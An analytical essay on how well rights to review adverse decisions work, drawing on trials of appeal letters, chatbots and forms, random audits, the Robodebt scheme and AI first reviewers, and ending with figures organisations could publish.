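Chatbots could address several of the reasons people give for not asking for review. They can explain a confusing letter, name the right form and draft an argument in a language the person barely speaks. They can also tell a patient that insurers reverse most appealed denials. They are less useful to someone who fears losing an existing award or who can't get a document from a doctor.

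Whether AI tools narrow the gap between groups depends on who uses them. The invented insurer's poorer customers challenged 5% of refusals and its richer ones 13%. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which its users challenge refusals, and 20% of the poorer customers and 60% of the richer ones use it. The rates rise to 6% and 21%, which nearly doubles the gap even though nobody has become less likely to ask for a review.

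The American evidence is mixed. Cohen-Sasson used three features of writing style to flag complaints that looked AI-drafted. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70% of the others, so AI doesn't seem to be mainly a tool for habitual litigants. But the share of self-represented litigants who had a court fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42% to 36%. Combined with the average number of filings, those shares imply that filings by these poorer litigants rose by about 30%, while filings by other self-represented litigants rose by about 70%. AI may not explain the difference, since flagged complaints were no less likely than others to have a waiver.

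AI can also discourage people from complaining. According to Rose (2026) in *LeO*, the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, found that AI was more likely to influence consumers against complaining than towards it. This saves everyone time if the advice is right, but if it's wrong, the person never asks for review and the organisation never learns why.

### Do the new requests succeed as often?

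The extra complaints to the European Ombudsman in 2025 led to few extra inquiries. The office opened 415 inquiries from 2,264 complaints in 2024, or about 18 per 100. In 2025 it received 1,226 more complaints and opened 77 more inquiries, or about six per 100 additional complaints. Many of the new complaints may have fallen outside its powers. But an office with a fixed staff can open only a limited number of inquiries, so the rate of inquiries per complaint would have fallen somewhat even if the new complaints were as good as the old ones.

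Among finished cases in the American courts, judges dismissed 61% of the flagged complaints and 54% of the others, even though the flagged complaints cited more legal authorities and so looked more professional. Chatbots may have helped people file claims that a lawyer would have advised against, or people who paste in unedited AI text may also handle the rest of their case badly. People who edited a draft carefully probably weren't flagged.

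Flagged complaints made up less than a fifth of Cohen-Sasson's finished cases, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the average dismissal rate by only about one point. That fits with Shah and Levy, who saw little overall change in how self-represented cases end.

The number of successes can rise even when the success rate falls, as in the insurer example. A falling rate also doesn't prove that AI has brought in weak cases. The success rate of PIP appeals fell from 76% to 65% over six years in which the number of appeals also fell.

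### How institutions cope

When requests multiply, delay is often the first response because nobody has to decide on it. Hatcher said the Fair Work Commission's performance had "started to slip" despite efforts to expand capacity. Delay also reduces the workload because some people give up, but they are the people who can't wait rather than those with weak cases.

Shorter reviews keep the queue down but are less accurate. American federal courts may be moving toward them. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating more than two and a half times as many entries in court records per court as before capable AI, because there were more cases and each produced more documents. Yet the cases took no longer to finish, so judges and their staff must either have worked more hours or spent less time on each document. When platforms sent moderators home in 2020, Facebook warned users that it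 might not review their appeals at all.

Restricting access to appeals can shrink a backlog quickly. Britain's tribunal backlog fell from 313,000 in 2013 to 140,000 in 2014, after the government restricted some appeal rights and made most benefit claimants ask for reconsideration first. The IFS estimates, as an upper bound, that the benefits tribunal would receive at least three times as many PIP appeals if everyone who asked for reconsideration could have gone straight there. But 30–40% of those who ask are refused again and go no further, which reduces the tribunal's workload even if some had good cases and were too tired to continue.

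Fees deter people according to what is at stake and what they can afford. Someone wrongly refused £40 won't pay £50 to get it back, however strong the case. From 2013 to 2017, Britain charged up to £1,200 to take an employment claim to a hearing, and claims fell by roughly two-thirds. When the Supreme Court struck the fees down, it noted that the share of successful claims had also fallen, so the fees had evidently not screened out the weak ones. Australia has considered charging for freedom-of-information requests in response to AI-written ones. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, so benefit agencies there would need another way to limit demand.

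The Fair Work Commission is also changing its forms to make people disclose their use of AI. This won't reduce the number of cases, but if people answer honestly, it could provide the evidence missing from the argument about causes. They may not answer honestly if they suspect staff will take AI-assisted claims less seriously.

Automated sorting is already common. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools to deal with the surge, mostly for one step such as detecting fake medical certificates. The European Ombudsman has hired an AI officer and set up a taskforce, partly to reduce complaints outside the office's mandate, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). Software that groups similar requests or finds a missing page can give reviewers more time to think,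 but letting software close requests is riskier. If it wrongly closed 1% of the 20.5 million appeals in the largest projection, 205,000 people would lose their appeal without anyone reading it.

In 14 of the cases, governments had responded to the surge by adding friction, such as access limits. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most floods, as they have before, and to fall hardest on people who are poor or less able to use digital services. Even those who have never used a chatbot will face the same fee or closed web form as those who have. Rebuilding a service to handle more requests can take years, so an agency that waits until the surge arrives may have few options other than friction.

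## Choosing what to change

Which change to a review right will correct the most errors depends on the stage at which wrong decisions go uncorrected. In the 2019 audit of Medicare Advantage, wrong denials stood mainly because nobody had appealed them, so the priority was to increase appeals. British immigration reviewers upheld most of the wrong refusals in the inspectors' sample, so the reviewing had to improve first.

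### Making it easier to ask

The largest trial of making review easier to request involved property tax. In Dallas County, Texas, an appraisal office estimates what each home is worth, usually with statistical models that staff oversee, and the owner pays tax on the result. Owners who think the estimate is too high can protest for free. In *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) sent letters to 50,394 households, chosen at random from 78,462 that had not yet protested. A basic letter pointed to step-by-step instructions. A fuller one also included an argument the owner could copy onto the form, based on a similar house nearby that had recently sold for less.

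Without a letter, 87 in every 1,000 households protested on their own, and 68 of them won a lower valuation. The fuller letter raised those numbers to about 122 and 94. The basic letter increased protests by roughly half as much, so a large part of the difficulty seems to be working out what to argue.

The extra protests succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 78% for protests by households that got no letter. This is good evidence that people who stay silent can have cases nearly as strong as those who complain. But the trial mostly covered homes for which an algorithm had found a cheaper comparable sale, and the letter included that evidence. The letter may therefore have strengthened some cases as well as prompting owners to pursue cases they already had.

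Nathan and colleagues also estimated, in dollars, how much the paperwork deters people. Another part of their study found that each extra $100 at stake raised the chance of a protest by about 2.1 percentage points. The fuller letter raised that chance by about five points among people who read it, as much as an extra $232 at stake would have. A free procedure can therefore deter people as much as a substantial fee, and $232 is a minimum because recipients still had to fill in the form.

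Simpler official notices can have a similar effect. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli tested reminders to Americans who had not claimed a tax credit. They reported in 2015 that 23% of those who got a simplified notice claimed it, compared with 14% of those who got a more complicated one. These people were claiming money for the first time, and disputing a refusal probably takes more confidence.

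A chatbot can give the same kind of help interactively. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, gave 645 Dallas households a website with instructions and evidence for a protest, and gave a random half of them an AI chatbot as well. The chatbot raised the share who protested without a paid agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. These households were unusually willing to protest, since even the lower figure is nearly five times the rate among households without a letter in the earlier trial. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households, which suggests the chatbot widened the gap between groups, but the sample is too small to establish this firmly.

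Help with forms also leaves some obstacles in place. In *Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2023) found that minority homeowners in Indiana appealed less, partly because they lacked information and partly because they expected discrimination. In a second experiment, assessors did treat homeowners of different races differently. A better letter can supply the missing information, but it can't stop reviewers from treating homeowners unfairly.

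Human advisers cost far more than letters. Representatives in US disability claims received $1.2 billion in fees in 2019, according to NBER's *Legal Representation in Social Security Disability Insurance Claims*. Hoynes and colleagues found that representation from the start led to earlier awards but did not detectably change how many people eventually received one.

A randomised trial in Massachusetts found even less benefit. Law students at Harvard offered free representation to a random 78 of 207 people with appeals over unemployment benefits. State staff had made the first decisions, and judges heard the appeals. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* reports that the offer didn't detectably change who won, and that it lengthened cases from 37 days to 53. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, points out that the judges gathered documents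 and questioned witnesses themselves, so they were already doing much of a lawyer's job. Everyone in the trial had sought help on their own, and 39% of those who got no offer found a representative elsewhere. With only 207 cases, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. It also didn't include people who never appealed.

Together, the trials suggest that money is better spent on helping people ask for a review than on representing them at the hearing. A letter that contains an argument they can use reaches people who would otherwise do nothing, while a lawyer at the hearing mostly helps people who have already got that far. The organisation then has to pay for enough reviewers to handle the extra requests, or the letter will only lengthen the queue.

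### Sending cases on without a request

With automatic referral, people don't have to request the next review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, so patients who would have given up after a second refusal still have their cases reviewed.

The rule could also change how insurers handle the first appeal, because an insurer that expects an outsider to see the file has a reason to review it more carefully or reverse the denial. The inspector general has suggested this explanation for the gap in KFF's 2025 figures, in which insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 47% in Medicaid.

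Comparing one company across markets gives this some support. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, which has automatic referral, but no more than 48% in Medicaid and 54% in the federal marketplace. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid without automatic referral, and Kaiser reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage.

Several other things could produce the gap between 67% and 47%. Medicare patients may need more hospital and nursing care, and hospitals have billing staff who can pick strong cases and supply missing records. Medicare Advantage insurers must also follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules, which give appellants a clear standard to cite. If Medicaid patients appeal a larger share of the denials that are less likely to be overturned, their reversal rate will be lower even if the insurers are equally careful. A state could settle the question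 by introducing automatic referral for a random half of its Medicaid plans and comparing the results.

The bigger weakness is that the referral starts only after somebody appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers upheld roughly 90,000 denials on appeal in 2024, so the outside reviewer could see at most about 2% of all denials. Sending every denial to an outside reviewer would take nearly 1,400 full-time staff, at half an hour per denial.

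An insurer could start by sending the most serious denials, such as those for nursing facilities, to a reviewer automatically, since most of them go unchallenged. But these files would contain no letter from the patient or new records from the doctor. If insurers reverse so many of these denials on appeal because hospitals supply missing documents, a reviewer who sees only the original file will uphold many of them. The referral therefore has to include a request to the hospital for whatever is missing.

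### Auditing the refusals nobody challenged

A random audit can measure errors among people who never complain, and it costs surprisingly little. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

cases. If about 30% of unchallenged refusals are wrong and the auditor wants to be within 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0009, or about 900 cases. The number of refusals barely matters once it is large.

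| Unchallenged refusals | Cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 |
| 10,000 | 823 |
| 100,000 | 889 |
| 1 million | 896 |

Auditors can judge an agency's decisions from a random sample. Auditing 900 cases at half an hour each takes 450 hours, less than a third of one reviewer's year. If the agency makes ten times as many decisions, it needs ten times as many reviewers to keep up with appeals but hardly any more auditors, because the sample can stay about the same size.

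Comparing ten regions with the same precision as a single sample of 900 takes about 9,000 cases, and finding rare faults can take even more. If a fault affects one refusal in 10,000, a sample of 900 has only about a 9% chance of containing at least one example, and an auditor would need about 30,000 cases to be 95% sure of finding one. Complaints are a better way to discover such faults because the people affected have a reason to come forward.

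The best-studied programme of random checks, at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, shows how an audit can fail even when the sample is good. The Board decides disputes over veterans' disability and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

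Because the selection was random, researchers could compare the checked drafts with the rest. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, examined nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the decisions failed in court. The comparison could have missed a benefit if judges took more care because any draft might be checked, since the unchecked decisions would have improved too.

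Ho and colleagues think the checks failed largely because of how the Board used them. It reported the results to Congress as an accuracy rate, usually between 91% and 95%, so every error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. Yet the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that veterans appealed after the attorneys had passed them as free of error, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works. The attorneys and the court were therefore applying very different standards, though this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the passed decisions were faulty, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal.

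The Board's later checks had similar problems. In 2023 it was sampling about 300 drafts a month, enough by its own calculation to estimate a year's accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. But its attorneys counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and judges could ignore what the attorneys found, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Over the previous three years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, most often because the Board had not explained its findings properly, a problem the checks left out. The Board had also lost some data, so GAO couldn't verify the accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined.

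A court that returns a decision because it was badly explained hasn't found that the veteran was entitled to benefits, so neither percentage is a true error rate. To measure its true error rate, an organisation should have outside auditors decide a sample of cases afresh, without seeing the original results, and publish how often they reach a different result. It must also correct the wrong refusals they find, even though the people affected didn't ask for review.

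Auditors can find more errors per hour by choosing suspicious cases. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tested a program that changes an applicant's sex, race and age group to those of the favoured group, scores the application again and flags it if the outcome changes. Checking the program's 5% highest-ranked decisions found 55% of the people harmed because of these characteristics, compared with 6% when auditors chose by group membership.

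That result is less impressive than it sounds because Barach counted people as harmed if the same change of characteristics would have reversed their rejection, so the program was largely finding cases that met its own definition. The program also misses bias that works through details it hasn't been told to change, such as a postcode. The main test used old US census records instead of real job applications. A targeted audit can't estimate the overall error rate, because it deliberately picks unusual cases. An agency could spend most of its auditors' time on suspicious refusals and still check 900 randomly chosen ones to estimate that rate.

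### Putting a person in before the refusal goes out

Organisations can catch some errors before they reach the person affected. Many programs produce a confidence score with each decision, and an organisation can have staff review the refusals with the lowest scores before issuing them. Nobody has to complain, and staff spend their time on the cases the software handles poorly.

A large trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden tested a similar idea. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a system in which AI scored the images for risk and sent the highest-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one. In the 2023 results, the AI group had 44% fewer readings and slightly more cancers detected (6.1 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1). Because a radiologist still read every image, the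 trial supports using AI to decide which cases get a second reader, but gives much weaker support for letting software refuse people without human review whenever its confidence is high.

Confidence scores can't reveal errors that the software makes with high confidence. Suppose the French insurer's program proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 112 are wrong. Forty come from the faulty date rule, and 72 from difficult judgments about damage. The program gives the date refusals high confidence scores, since 6 May is plainly before 1 June. If the insurer sends the 300 least certain refusals to staff, those 300 might include 60 of the 72 bad judgments about damage and none of the date errors. Staff who catch 80% of the errors they see will correct 48. Of the 64 wrong refusals that still go out, 40 are date errors.

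Software can also be badly *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A program that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will keep many doubtful cases away from staff. The insurer can check for this by sending staff a random sample of the confident refusals. If staff overturn 20% of them, the confidence scores are a poor way to decide which cases can skip human review.

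The cost of a mistake also matters. If refusing a €20,000 claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the customer's expected loss is €1,000, compared with €60 for a €200 claim with a 30% chance. Sorting by uncertainty alone would put the smaller claim first. Sorting by expected loss is also flawed, because €200 may matter more to a poor customer than €20,000 does to a rich one.

An organisation that adds an early check by staff should also promise to keep review on request, because meaningful staff involvement in a decision can remove the statutory right to human intervention.

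### Repairing a fault for everyone it affected

When an appeal exposes a faulty rule in the software, the organisation can search its records for everyone affected and correct their decisions without waiting for them to ask. Only dates in which the day and month are both 12 or lower can be read two ways, so the French insurer could list every refusal with such an invoice date and check each one against the start of the policy, perhaps in an afternoon.

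Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when nobody does this. From 2016 the government used software to look for overpaid welfare recipients. The software compared the earnings recipients reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If a recipient provided no other evidence, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman received benefits from July to December, then found a job and earned A$2,000 a fortnight until June. Her A$26,000 income for the year, averaged over 26 fortnights, came to A$1,000 each, so she appeared to have been earning in the months when she truthfully reported nothing. The department would demand its money back unless she could produce payslips, sometimes from years before.

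People could ask for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal, and some of them won. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and he made several similar rulings that year. The department didn't challenge them in a higher court, but it kept using averages. The tribunal didn't generally publish rulings at that level, and they didn't bind the department in other people's cases.

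Settling with individuals protected the scheme for longer. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left little for the court to decide. The government did not concede that such a debt had no valid legal basis until November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. Carney had first ruled more than two and a half years earlier.

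When the judge Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and it would have cost the government far less to stop claiming the debts after the first tribunal rulings.

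Review worked for the people whose debts Carney overturned, but no one had both the duty and the power to ask how many other debts had the same flaw. The department had a financial reason not to ask, because an honest answer would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did investigate in 2017, but it concentrated on how the department ran the scheme and did not resolve whether averaging was lawful. An outside body can also miss such a flaw if it examines the procedure but accepts the rule behind it.

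A stronger arrangement would let the tribunal or ombudsman order a search for similar cases and require the organisation to respond publicly within a fixed time. The organisation should also have to either appeal against a ruling or apply it to everyone. Managers could avoid this duty by settling strong cases before a ruling, so it should also cover settlements that share a cause. Correcting similar cases together works better for mistakes in a rule than for mistakes of judgment, because a search can find every misread date but not every disabled claimant whose assessor misjudged how far they could walk.

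### Asking for a little more effort

Some organisations may want to make it harder to request a review, hoping that people with weak cases will give up. The best estimate of the effect comes from an experiment on Reddit, a website of discussion forums run by volunteer moderators. Moderators can ban users, who may then appeal to them. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) built a program that answers each appeal with a link to a form. The banned user has to name the rule they broke, describe their behaviour, explain how they would act in future and pick out acceptable comments from a list of five. Moderators see the appeal only once the user has finished the form.

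For four months in 2022, the researchers used the program for a random half of ban appeals on a picture-sharing forum with more than 29 million members.

| | Ordinary appeals | Appeals with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that got a reply from a moderator | 263 | 105 |
| Bans lifted | 48 | 42 |

With the form, moderators had 70% fewer appeals to review and lifted almost as many bans. Users who finished it typically took less than five minutes. Abusive users were especially likely to give up, and only five of 57 abusive appeals reached a moderator. Many users with weak cases also gave up. The researchers used the wording of users' first messages to predict which appeals moderators would normally grant, and users with better prospects were more likely to finish.

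The results are less reassuring about people with good cases. The share of users who got back in fell from 11.0% to 9.5%. That difference could easily be chance, but so few users succeeded that the true effect could be anything from a small rise to a fall of about half. The form also gave moderators information that made them more willing to say yes, so it might have driven away some users who deserved to return while helping others persuade the moderators. Those two effects would roughly cancel out in the totals.

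Most of the people who gave up were not abusive either. Of the 311 abandoned appeals, about 259 contained nothing that the researchers' software classed as toxic. Atreja and colleagues had no information on users' age, education or first language, so they couldn't tell what kinds of people gave up. They acknowledge that an English form may have been harder for people with another first language. Moderators replied to a larger share of the appeals they saw when users were sent to the form, but only 24% of those users got a reply from a person, compared with 60% of users who weren't sent to it.

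Lifting a ban is also different from correcting a mistake. The moderators wanted to know whether users had understood the rules and would behave better, and willingness to fill in a form is some evidence of that. But it does not show whether an insurer misread an invoice. For a disability benefit, requiring another form may even favour weaker claims, because the people with the strongest claims can be the least able to complete it.

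An organisation that adds a step like this should ask only for information that the reviewer will use, and offer help by phone. Staff should also review a random sample of the requests people abandon. If they would have granted as large a share of those as of the completed requests, the form is reducing work by deterring people with valid requests.

### Software as the first reviewer

The opposite approach is to accept every request and have AI read it first. *Reviewing the Reviewer*, by Du, Li and Huang (2026), describes a system on a large online marketplace. Two of the three researchers work for Amazon. When the platform restricts a seller, the seller can appeal to a human reviewer. If that reviewer rejects the appeal, a more senior one reviews it again. The AI system reads the rejected appeals and predicts what the senior reviewer will decide. It can also request more information.

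Over four weeks from January 2026, the system agreed with the senior reviewers in 132 of 136 cases. It would have reinstated 47 of the 48 sellers the reviewers had reinstated, and none of those they had kept out. In an earlier test, a language model that only read the case file agreed with the senior reviewers 71% of the time. The full system agreed 96% of the time because it compared each case with past ones and had to identify the check that supported each conclusion.

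A model can agree with senior staff and still be wrong, since both could make the same mistake. Du and colleagues also found that senior reviewers often reversed a rejection because they had done extra work, such as checking a supplier's records or having someone look in a warehouse. Newer models are much stronger than the one in this system, but they still can't use information that isn't in the file. A useful AI reviewer therefore needs access to the same records as a senior employee, and must be able to ask the person for a document.

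When one program reviews a decision made by another, it may repeat the first program's errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

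Shared data can be worse than shared habits of reasoning. Suppose customers challenge all 112 of the French insurer's wrong refusals, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes in judging damage. If the reviewer reads the original invoices, it may also catch 90% of the date errors, leaving about 11 wrong refusals. If it reads only the field containing "6 May", it will miss all 40 date errors, leaving about 47. Buying the reviewer from another company wouldn't help, because the error was in the data before either program ran.

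The law generally doesn't count such a program as human review, however well it performs. The GDPR, its British replacement and the EU's new consumer credit rules all give people a right to human intervention. The Digital Services Act, though, rules out only *solely* automated decisions on complaints, so software could do most of the reading. In Medicare Advantage, a physician who wasn't involved in the original denial must decide an appeal about medical necessity.

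These rules still allow software to approve the requests it rates as convincing, while people decide all the others, forming their own view before they see the program's assessment. The customer whose invoice shows 5 June gets paid in minutes, and nobody loses a review because a program rejected their request. Some approvals will be undeserved, and no customer will report those, so the organisation has to audit a sample of the software's approvals.

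### What to publish

The figures below would let outsiders judge how well an organisation's right to human review works. Organisations should report each figure as both a count and a percentage, and should track the decisions made in a given period through to their final outcome.

| Figure | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Adverse decisions, by type and by whether software, staff or both made them | The denominator for every other rate |
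| Requests received, abandoned, rejected as invalid and decided | The uptake rate, and how many people the procedure loses |
| Decisions reversed, with and without new evidence | The reversal rate, and whether the first decision was wrong on its own file |
| Requests and reversals by age, language, income or area | Finding out who does not ask |
| Errors in a random sample of unchallenged refusals, with the margin of error | The correction rate |
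| Working time on upheld refusals, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Checking that the review is real |
| Faults found, people affected, and people repaid without having to ask | Whether one person's complaint helps anyone else |
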